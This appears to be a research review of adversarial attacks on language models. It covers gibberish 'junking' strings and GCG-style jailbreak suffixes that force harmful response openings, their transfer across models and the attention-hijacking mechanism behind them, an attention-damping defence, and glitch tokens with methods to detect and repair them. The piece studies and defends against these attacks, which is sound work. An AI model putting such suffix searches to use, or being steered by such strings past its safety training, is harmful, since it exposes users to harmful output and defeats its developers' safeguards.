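Attacks on chat models usually add a short string to a readable request. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) showed that gibberish alone could make LLaMA2-7b-chat return a web address chosen by the attacker. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) studied how hard such strings are to find when the target is the opening of a harmful response, and called this the "junking problem". The problem is somewhat older than they suggest, since Zou and colleagues had already used the string as the whole user message in their test with exact harmful sentences as targets.

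Rando and Vaiter deliberately chose a very simple method that uses no gradient. The string has 100 tokens and begins as 100 exclamation marks. At each step the program moves to the next position, tests five random tokens from the vocabulary there, and keeps the best one if it lowers the loss. After the last position it returns to the first. The limit of 100,000 evaluations allows 20,000 steps, so the program visits each position 200 times and tries about 1,000 random tokens there, a small fraction of the vocabulary.

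They ran this on four models of about 7 billion parameters, with 50 target openings each. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated the responses from 1 to 10 for harmfulness and for how well they continued the target. A run counted as a success if any response during it scored 10 on both.

| Model | Success rate | Evaluations needed, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 ± 28,374 |
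| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 ± 32,729 |
| LLaMA 2 Chat 7B | 62% | 33,536 ± 33,548 |
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 ± 34,573 |

On average, the loss fell close to zero after about 10,000 steps. For most targets, the final string made the model produce the intended opening almost word for word, and the model usually continued in a similar way. The standard deviations show that the effort required varied greatly between targets.

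Rando and Vaiter conclude that Gemma is more robust than the other models, but only Mistral's rate clearly differs from the rest. With 50 targets, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the gap between Gemma and LLaMA or Qwen could easily be chance.

The rates are probably also somewhat too high, because the judge scored many responses per run and a single perfect score counted as success. If the judge wrongly gave full marks to one response in a thousand, and its errors were independent, a run with 1,000 different responses would have a 63% chance of a false success. The real error rate is unknown, but requiring a coherent continuation excludes the incoherent text that misled the judge in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, and the near-exact openings show that the search itself worked.

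Searching for a suffix is easier. Rando and Vaiter cite earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used a similar random search but kept the harmful request and surrounded it with a carefully written template. They reached 100% success on the same targets and models with far fewer evaluations and strings of around 20 tokens. Rando and Vaiter tried different lengths and found that 100 tokens gave the best balance, while 200 brought little further gain within the budget. They infer that an ordinary attack owes much of its success to meaningful text, and that a junk string needs extra tokens to compensate. This is plausible, but the comparison changes both the request and the template, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

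Rando and Vaiter also compared the perplexity of the strings with that of 3,000 GPT-4 conversations, and the two ranges hardly overlapped. The models predicted the junk strings far less well than normal text of the same length, and the gap was wider than other researchers had found for suffix attacks. Developers could easily detect the strings with a perplexity filter. Rando and Vaiter say that junking isn't a realistic threat and present it as a way to diagnose models. Their method also feeds token numbers straight into the model, and a tokenizer might split the same string differently if someone typed it.

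### Are these strings "natural backdoors"?

Rando and Vaiter call their strings "natural backdoors". A backdoor is usually a trigger that someone planted on purpose, and "natural" suggests that ordinary training created similar triggers by accident. Their experiment proves that inputs leading to harmful text exist and are easy to find, but the claim that training tied those particular strings to harmful text is much stronger.

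Finding a string that produces a given opening may not be evidence that the training data contained anything like it, because there are so many possible strings. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, there are around 10⁴⁴⁸ strings of 100 tokens. If only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ produced the opening, there would still be around 10⁴⁸ that did.

A program that tests 100,000 strings out of 10⁴⁴⁸ will find a rare one only if changes that bring a string closer to one that works also lower the loss, as they apparently do. Rando and Vaiter found that no single token dominated and that small improvements were enough to reach the target. If the loss starts at 50 and each of 100 positions can lower it by 0.5, the search can reach zero by improving one position at a time. This doesn't require the model to have stored a link between the string and the output. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda similarly,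 as many tiny changes to an image adding up to a large effect.

Training still determines which outputs a search can reach. He and Glass tried 500 random sequences of common words as targets and reached none of them. The targets had at most eight words and the inputs could have up to fifteen, so a shortage of possible inputs doesn't explain the failure. Cherepanova and Zou's failure with random tokens also supports this. Models produce fluent text more readily than word salad, and harmful text is fluent. Over 70% of the insults that He and Glass's search made probable on the support model had never appeared in its training data. The model had generalised from harmless sentences about, for example, killing a computer process.

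So training did give the model the ability to write the harmful text, and safety training failed to suppress that ability for gibberish inputs. This is a weakness, but it isn't a backdoor. Rando and Vaiter cite the strings' high perplexity as further support for their term, yet a search that draws tokens at random will produce improbable strings whatever the cause. Cherepanova and Zou found that their strings were about as improbable as random tokens, whereas a planted trigger can be an ordinary word.

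Two experiments would be more informative. Rando and Vaiter could repeat the search with harmless targets of the same length and predictability. If the search reached these just as easily, the harmful targets would not be special. Someone could also train the same model twice from different random starting weights and check whether strings found on one copy work on the other. If they did, that would be better evidence that the training data created them.

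### What a failed search shows

Shortly before GCG appeared, safety-trained chat models looked fairly resistant to this kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing methods: ARCA, which swaps tokens, and GBDA, which searches with a smooth approximation of the choice of tokens. They controlled 30 tokens and tried to make a model output one to three toxic tokens after a harmless conversation. ARCA succeeded 67% to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which has no safety training. On Vicuna, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

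Either Vicuna was robust or the searches were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built tests on GPT-2 that were known to have a solution. GPT-2 nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", for instance, but a closing bracket can become the most probable continuation if the text before the name opens a bracket. Carlini and colleagues tried up to a million random strings in front of such words, recorded any rare continuations, and made those the targets. They then tested whether each method could find any string that produced the same continuation.

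ARCA solved 11% of these tests and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 31% and 10%. Both methods missed most of the strings that existed, even on a model that is easy to attack.

A failed search is weak evidence that no string exists if the search usually misses strings that do exist. For example, if we think there is a 50% chance that a string exists, and a search that finds existing strings 11% of the time comes back empty, the chance only drops to 47%. He and Glass had a better basis for their negative results, because on one model their search recovered 83% of the replies they knew to be reachable. A failure there would lower the same 50% to about 15%, provided that the unknown targets were no harder to find than the known ones. They may well be harder, in which case the chance would drop less.

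Carlini and colleagues had another reason to doubt that the failed text attacks showed robustness. When they attacked models that accept both pictures and text by altering the picture, they succeeded every time. The language model inside could evidently be pushed into toxic output, and the difficulty was finding tokens that did it. They conjectured that a better text search would succeed. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month, and it worked on Vicuna.

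By the same reasoning, strings may well exist for the 24 targets that Rando and Vaiter failed to reach on Gemma, since their program used no gradient and stopped after 100,000 evaluations. Bhargava and colleagues couldn't make Falcon-7b produce 54% of the tokens they drew uniformly at random, but strings may exist for those too, so their paper presents its figures as lower bounds.

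## Whether one string works on every prompt and every model

A string that derails one model on one prompt may have no effect on other prompts or other models. Its reliability is how often it works on the prompt it was made for, and its universality is the share of other prompts on which it works in the same model. A string transfers if it also works on a model that wasn't used to find it.

The same attack on the same prompt and model can succeed on one try and fail on the next, because a program usually draws each token at random. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, therefore generated ten responses to every attack and recorded both the average score and the best one. The two can differ greatly, since an attack that works one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

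A string can have one of these properties and lack the others. Cherepanova and Zou's gibberish strings made a model output an exact sentence, but most stopped working when a single token changed, so they would probably fail inside another prompt. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) found strings that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. A string can also work on nearly every request to one model and on none to another.

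Some outputs are easier than others to trigger with one string on every prompt. Wallace and colleagues considered it impossible to make a strong language model produce one fixed sentence after every input, because the model also continues what the user wrote, so they aimed for a kind of content instead. Attacks on chat models usually aim for an opening that agrees to the request, which fits any request.

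### The first results

Wallace and colleagues tested universality on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a classifier labels by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, putting a common negative pronoun in front of the second sentence cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which they had not used to search for the word, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. But on pairs where the second sentence contradicts the first, even the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, so the attack was universal only for some kinds of input.

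Strings transferred less well in a test on models that answer questions by selecting words from a paragraph. A string containing "new york" made the original model give that answer to 47% of "where" questions, but three other models did so only 6% to 9% of the time. A new string, found by searching on two copies of the original model, raised the rate on one of the three to 31%, and deleting some of its tokens raised it to 51%. The first search had evidently fitted its string to quirks of one model.

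A universal string can work because of what its words ordinarily mean, rather than because of a strange weakness in the model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on a classifier of film reviews and cut its accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 9%. Sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging ones cut it to 11%. Both methods mostly found insulting adjectives, which would make a review sound more negative to a person too. Wallace and colleagues had excluded such words.

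In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues used GCG to find one suffix for 25 harmful requests at once, then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them on Vicuna-7B and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes tailored to a single request did worse on Llama-2, working on that request only 56% of the time.

They also tried strings from open models on closed ones, using 388 new requests. The percentages are attack success rates.

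| Strings used | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two strings from Vicuna models | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One string from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four strings | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row has the most striking numbers, but it counts a request as a success if any of four strings works, so it doesn't measure how well one string transfers. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight responses per request and counted a success if any was harmful. Still, a single string worked on over a third of requests to several models whose weights they had never seen, which was new. Success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models continued to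 improve.

### Evidence against broad transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models, then measured how much the strings raised the rate of harmful responses on 13 open models. The strings had some effect on a few models, but the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Strings made on either Llama2-7B-Chat or Llama2-13B-Chat also failed on the other.

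The resistant models had all gone through preference alignment. Models that had learned to refuse only by copying example responses were much easier to break, and strings found on them generally worked on new requests, including requests on other subjects. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama2-7B on conversations with responses from Llama2-7B-Chat. The resulting model gave harmful responses to 0.2% of plain requests, but GCG broke it within a few steps.

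These results don't contradict the earlier ones as much as the title suggests. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little on GPT-4. They also used more varied requests and a stricter judge. The Llama 2 results are weak evidence about transfer, because strings made on Llama2-13B-Chat barely worked even on that model, raising harmful responses by only 4 points. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours and don't claim that no transferable strings exist.

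*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and found that they transferred better to models in the same family than to those outside it. Strings optimised on Qwen3-4B succeeded roughly 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, counting only cases where they had worked on Qwen3-4B itself. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings optimised on several tasks succeeded 7.7% of the time. By contrast, *SlotGCG* (2026), which also searches for the best places in the prompt to insert tokens, reports strong transfer from Vicuna-7B to several closed models.

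GCG can also do poorly when it has access to the target's weights. In *AnchorRep* (2026), it broke Mistral on 77% of requests and Llama-3-8B on 5%. *AnchorRep* attributes Llama's lower rate to Meta's safety training, which is plausible, though the search may have missed strings that would have worked.

Attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues found that strings from Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's strings did on Llama. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the same pattern for human-written attacks in a public competition. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. So a high transfer rate may mainly reflect a weak target or a strong attack.

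### How a suffix takes over the start of an answer

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) investigated why some suffixes work on many more requests than others. They used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, optimising each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

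Chat programs insert a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the answer to mark the change of speaker. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens, so the suffix can affect that word only through attention.

Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked all attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens. Nearly all the attacks then failed, whereas blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped only some. To check whether the suffix worked only by making the model open with an agreeing word, they wrote an agreeing opening into the response and blocked the same connections again. For most suffixes, over 60% of the attacks still failed.

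They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. When they copied the attention output at the fixed tokens from the successful run into the failed one, most of the failed attacks succeeded. Together, the two tests show that the connection from the suffix to these few tokens is almost always necessary for an attack to succeed, and usually sufficient.

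They then measured how much of the attention output at the last fixed token came from the suffix:

dominance of the suffix = (s · y) / (y · y)

Here *y* is the vector that attention adds at this position in one layer, *s* is the part that comes from the suffix, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose *y* is (4, 2), of which the suffix contributes (3, 2), the request (0.5, 0) and the remaining tokens (0.5, 0). The suffix then scores 16/20, or 0.8, and the request scores 0.1.

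In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten commands to comply. The request's share shrank; in one example, it began to fall after about the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated from about the fifteenth. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this "hijacking".

More universal suffixes tend to hijack more strongly. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance in layer 20 was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), which leaves about 70% of the variation in rank unexplained. The correlation persisted when only attacks that ended in a refusal were counted, so the dominance isn't just a by-product of success.

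There is also some causal evidence that suffixes are more universal when they draw more attention from the fixed tokens. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG to favour suffixes that do this, average universality rose from 11% to 21% on Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1. On Qwen2.5 it rose from 35% to 39%, which is within the margin of error.

The same finding suggests a defence that needs no retraining. For every prompt, the defence ranks the connections from the user's text to the fixed tokens by attention weight and multiplies the top 1% by 0.1. Ben-Tov and colleagues tried it on 1,500 attacks per model, chosen so that about 60% had worked before. They measured utility with MMLU and with AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

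| Model | Attack success | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

A loss of about two points or less is small for this much protection. However, the test used existing strings, and an attacker who ran the search with the defence switched on might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker connections.

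Ball and colleagues averaged a model's internal vectors for harmful prompts, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and called the result the refusal direction. They measured how far each suffix pushed a prompt's vector back along this direction, using 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds that the suffix worked on another prompt were multiplied by 3.6 to 35, depending on the model. Similarity in meaning between the two prompts explained less than 5% of the variation.

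The two findings are consistent, since if the request contributes less at the point where the answer begins, less of what would cause a refusal reaches that point. But rewarding the push during the search raised success on Llama 3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1%. Both studies used only harmful requests, and a string that produces gibberish may work differently because it has no refusal to suppress.

### Why strings transfer at all

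Shared training data is the simplest explanation for the early results. In SNLI, certain words occur mostly in contradictions, so any model trained on it can learn to predict contradiction from those words. Wallace and colleagues used the words most strongly associated with contradiction as triggers, without any search. One model's accuracy on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first fell to between 1% and 4%.

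Shared pretraining data can't be enough to make suffixes transfer between chat models, though. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes transfer much less well between a model and a lightly fine-tuned version of it, and the two share all their pretraining data.

Zou and colleagues suspected that strings found using Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 but hardly at all on Claude 2 because Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT conversations. They proposed distilling other models in a similar way, by training copies on their outputs, to see whether transfer improved.

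In a later experiment of this kind on open models, Angell and colleagues trained three student models, each on 52,000 harmless instructions and the responses of a teacher model from another family. They added each student's own refusals to the training data so that it would keep refusing. After this training, attacks that worked on the students transferred better to the teachers in all three pairs, although the data included none of the teachers' responses to harmful requests.

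Angell and colleagues favour the broader explanation that attacks transfer between models that represent text in similar ways. To measure similarity, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others whose internal vectors were nearest in each model. They then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. Among 380 pairs of models, no pair with high similarity had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Training a model on the teacher's responses also made it more similar to the teacher, in one case raising the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. Distillation may therefore be just one way of giving two models the same features.

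Two models can have similar representations without their internal vectors being interchangeable. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) consider two networks that give the same output for every input, but have internal vectors that are rotated relative to each other. Any attack on the input works equally well on both. If an attack instead adds a fixed vector inside the first network, adding the same vector inside the second is as likely to hinder the attack as to help it, and the typical effect is only about √(2/(πH)) as large, where *H* is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%. In their experiments, vectors optimised on one language model also mostly failed on others of the same width. Such models can still be similar by Angell and colleagues' measure, because rotating a space doesn't change which points are neighbours.

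Researchers would have to train models specifically to separate the three explanations. If shared data is the cause, strings should transfer much better between two models trained separately on the same text than between models trained on different text. If distillation matters in itself, training a model on a teacher's harmless responses should improve transfer from that model to the teacher more than to an equally similar third model. If shared features are enough, similarity should predict transfer even between models with no data or teacher in common. The target models would also have to be about equally easy to break, since otherwise strings could transfer better to one target because it is weaker, not because it is more similar.

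## Glitch tokens

A glitch token is a single vocabulary entry that a model can't handle properly, usually because it was rare in training. It can act as a trigger string on its own, so nobody has to search for a combination of tokens. Glitch tokens often look like usernames or pieces of code, and users can type them by accident. Developers often reuse tokenizers, so the same glitch token can affect several models.

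### How Rumbelow and Watkins found them

Rumbelow and Watkins found glitch tokens by chance, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). They were developing a search for prompts that produce a chosen output, and wanted to see whether tokens with related meanings lie close together in the embeddings of GPT models. They sorted the embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each, expecting it to reflect the cluster's meaning. Instead, the same few odd strings kept turning up, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" (both begin with a space). Many of these strings had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257.

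Rumbelow and Watkins found little explanation of the tokens on the web, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 evaded such requests with replies like "I can't hear you", insulted the user, or spelled out a different word. Some answers changed from one try to the next even at a temperature of 0, when the model should always pick the most probable token. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens were almost equally probable, so rounding errors determined which one the model picked.

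They then asked the GPT-3 model to repeat every entry in the vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that GPT-3 seemed to fail on. That left 374 problem tokens, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The "merely confused" tokens were often parts of familiar words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". By 14 February 2023, nine days after the post appeared, OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT.

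### Why some entries are barely trained

Developers build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another, which they usually filter more carefully. If a string is common in the tokenizer's text but its source is left out of the training text, the vocabulary contains a token that hardly ever appears in training.

The token " davidjl" is a likely example. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". He suggests that it came from davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. That would be enough repetition for part of the name to get its own entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, and a forum full of numbers would be an obvious choice to exclude from the model's training data.

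Byte-pair encoding also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. It created " TheNitrome" as a step toward " TheNitromeFan", and the shorter token remained even though the tokenizer rarely uses it.

During training, the embedding of an input token normally changes only when the token occurs in the text. Otherwise it stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step. When the token later appears in a prompt, the model receives a vector it never learned to interpret.

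Land and Bartolo (2024) provide good evidence for this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp*. They confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL. GPT-J and Phi-2, which use the same tokenizer but different training data, have 200 and 103. GPT-NeoX has only 10, with a tokenizer of nearly the same size built from the dataset the model was trained on. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with different training data and has over 170. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the number of under-trained tokens rose each time the mismatch between the tokenizer's data and the model's grew.

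### Detecting them without testing every entry

Asking a model to repeat its whole vocabulary can take over 100,000 runs, so Land and Bartolo examine the weights first. Many models have two vectors for each token, one for reading it and one for computing its score as the next token. At every position in training, the loss pushes down the scores of all the tokens that weren't the right answer. A token that is never the right answer gets only these downward pushes, so the output vectors of unused tokens end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of tokens they know to be unused, call the result *u*, and compute for every token's output vector *e*

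distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

where |e| and |u| are the lengths of the vectors. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles, and a small distance makes a token suspicious. If a model has separate input vectors, Land and Bartolo use their length instead, because the input vectors of unused tokens tend to be short.

They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a normal token very probable. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all the prompts. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the suspicion scores closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing the 993 most suspicious tokens confirmed 175, compared with 191 when they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens, so the shortcut misses few.

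Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, collected 7,895 glitch tokens from ten models and built GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of them in embedding space. *GlitchProber* (2024) tests a sample of the vocabulary and trains a classifier to recognise glitch tokens from the model's attention patterns and other internal values. This takes 40% less time than earlier methods.

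GlitchMiner, by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), uses entropy to search for glitch tokens. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, from zero when one token has all the probability to a maximum when every token is equally likely. A model that has to repeat a normal token should give that token almost all the probability, so high entropy suggests a glitch token. GlitchMiner uses gradients to find vocabulary entries likely to raise entropy, much as HotFlip uses them to estimate the effect of a swap.

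*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) looks for glitch tokens using only a model's output weights, without running the model. The method found a Chinese glitch token in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, but users had already reported that token widely, so the result is little evidence of how many unknown ones it would find.

### How many of them derail a model

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) count far more glitch tokens than Land and Bartolo do. They gave ten open models three tasks for every vocabulary entry: repeat the string exactly, spell it character by character, and count its characters. An entry counts as a glitch token if the model fails any of the three. By this definition, Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451, or 11.86%. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 556 in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of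 a vocabulary of the same size.

The definition is too broad for anyone who wants to know which tokens derail a model. If a model says that a ten-letter string has nine letters, the answer is wrong but not degenerate. Tang and colleagues recounted the failures under narrower definitions, which makes it possible to separate the milder ones:

| Tokens that fail | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | All ten models |
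|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three tasks | 22,026 | 29,451 | 265,098 |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 | 23,706 | 207,604 |
| Repetition | 11,733 | 16,884 | 146,079 |

About a quarter of Llama's glitch tokens fail only the counting task. Tang and colleagues defend the task by pointing out that each model counts correctly for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so the failures mostly belong to particular tokens. This is a fair argument against the idea that the models can't count, but a token can be hard to count because it is long or unusual, without affecting the rest of an answer.

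Only 53% of Llama's glitch tokens, or about 9% of its vocabulary, fail the repetition task. The share of the vocabulary that seriously disrupts Llama's output is probably well below 9%, and may be closer to Land and Bartolo's 0.4%. The repetition task requires an exact match, so answering "physics" when the token is "ysics" would count as a failure, and Rumbelow and Watkins put most of their 374 tokens in the milder group. None of the three tasks records whether the response was gibberish, a loop or an insult.

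The benchmark results in *GlitchPatch* also suggest that most of these tokens do little harm in ordinary use. Across four benchmarks and ten models, 489 test questions contained a glitch token that Tang and colleagues could replace with other tokens for the same text. The replacement changed the result on only seven questions, improving five and worsening two.

Glitch tokens matter more when the answer depends on the exact string. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", a glitch token, as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested the models on answering questions about things with such names, copying sentences, and completing code. Accuracy averaged 45.2%, and rose to 67.8% when they replaced the glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text, so the glitch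 tokens must have caused many of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may have occurred because the names are obscure.

### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

A developer can stop the tokenizer from producing a glitch token by deleting the last merge that forms it. The model then receives the two shorter pieces instead.

Deleting a glitch token's merge rule can break other tokens that depend on it. In Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also forms it as a step in building "Infrastructure", which is a normal token. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on a word it used to handle.

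Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge of every glitch token and retested the whole vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens (about 8,100) but broke 9.73% of the normal ones (about 10,300), so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%. Deleting further merges, so that the tokens split into smaller pieces, broke still more normal tokens and had no consistent effect on the number of repairs.

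### Repairing tokens from outside the model

GlitchPatch changes only the list of token numbers that passes from the tokenizer to the model. After the tokenizer has finished, a program looks up each number in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any match with a sequence of normal tokens that stands for the same text. "Infrastructure" stays intact because its single token isn't in the table.

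To build the table, Tang and colleagues list the ways to write each glitch token with normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary. They rank the options with a quick estimate, then test up to eight of them on twelve prompts and compute a score:

U = (failures fixed / 12) − 2 × (successes broken / earlier successes) − 0.02 × (tokens added / 8)

Suppose the model passed 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and a replacement that adds two tokens fixes 6 of the 8 failures. If all four earlier successes still pass, the replacement scores 0.5 − 0.005 = 0.495. If one of them now fails, the score drops by 0.5 to −0.005. Tang and colleagues accept a replacement only if it scores above 0.05 and also passes seven separate test prompts, three before the scoring and four after. If no replacement qualifies, they keep the original token.

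They compared GlitchPatch with three repairs that work inside the model. *GlitchProber* adjusts a model's internal values while it runs. GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues had developed earlier, blends the embedding of a glitch token with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on that switches on when a glitch token appears. (Adversarial training, which changes the whole model, is another kind of repair.) The results cover ten models with about 1.6 million normal tokens between them:

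| Method | Glitch tokens fixed, average | Normal tokens broken, total | Preparation time, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GlitchProber* | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours |

GlitchPatch fixed between 80.5% and 91.0% of the glitch tokens, depending on the model, and lowered their average share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. It did nearly as well on tokens that had failed the repetition task, a more serious failure, fixing 82.24% of them. Much of this success comes from choosing a replacement separately for each token. When Tang and colleagues instead split every glitch token at its last merge, still leaving normal tokens unchanged, they fixed only 38% to 44% on the three models they tried.

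The zero in the table is expected, because the test presents each normal token without any glitch token. Nothing triggers a replacement, so the model gets exactly the same input as before. The other methods came close, breaking fewer than 0.05% of normal tokens. A more informative test put repaired glitch tokens into sentences and measured how accurately models answered questions about the surrounding words. With 500 sentences for each of three models, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

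GlitchPatch may also make models safer. Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, which gave unsafe responses 23.4% of the time on average. With GlitchPatch, the rate fell to 6.1%. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample.

Some glitch tokens have no replacement. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% are single bytes or other short units that normal tokens can't spell. Developers also have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model's weights, although this takes only about an hour on eight graphics processors. And because GlitchPatch changes only the input, it doesn't stop a model from producing junk tokens on its own.

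### Reports from GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in current models and cite one online report for each of GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Only the GPT-5 report clearly describes a glitch token.

In that report, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025), GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The model had evidently learned something about the token's meaning but couldn't reproduce the token. Finke found the token by looking for suspicious entries in the embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss models, which use the same tokenizer as GPT-5.

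About 936 tokens had very short embedding vectors, but almost all of these were reserved entries and bytes that normal text never contains. Contrary to the expected pattern, phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites had unusually long vectors, so a search for short ones would miss them. Finke found that GPT-5 could partly explain one of the adult phrases, which means it had seen the phrase in training, though probably only a few times.

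Some of these phrases have since appeared in OpenAI's products without anyone typing them. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep putting porn and gambling ads in titles?"), traces the reports to late January 2026, when developers noticed fragments of Chinese gambling advertisements in long sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In February, a model produced similar text when it should have called an external tool, although its instructions were clean and web search was off. OpenAI's support staff acknowledged the problem on 25 July and said they expected a future model update to fix it, but in August the fragments began to appear in the titles ChatGPT gives to conversations. 爱范儿 suspects junk entries in the vocabulary, which is plausible given what Finke found there. However, the strange token in these cases is in the output,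 and nobody has identified an input string that causes it.

For GPT-6, Tang and colleagues cite a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum. The report's title describes an endless repetition loop, which can occur without a glitch token.

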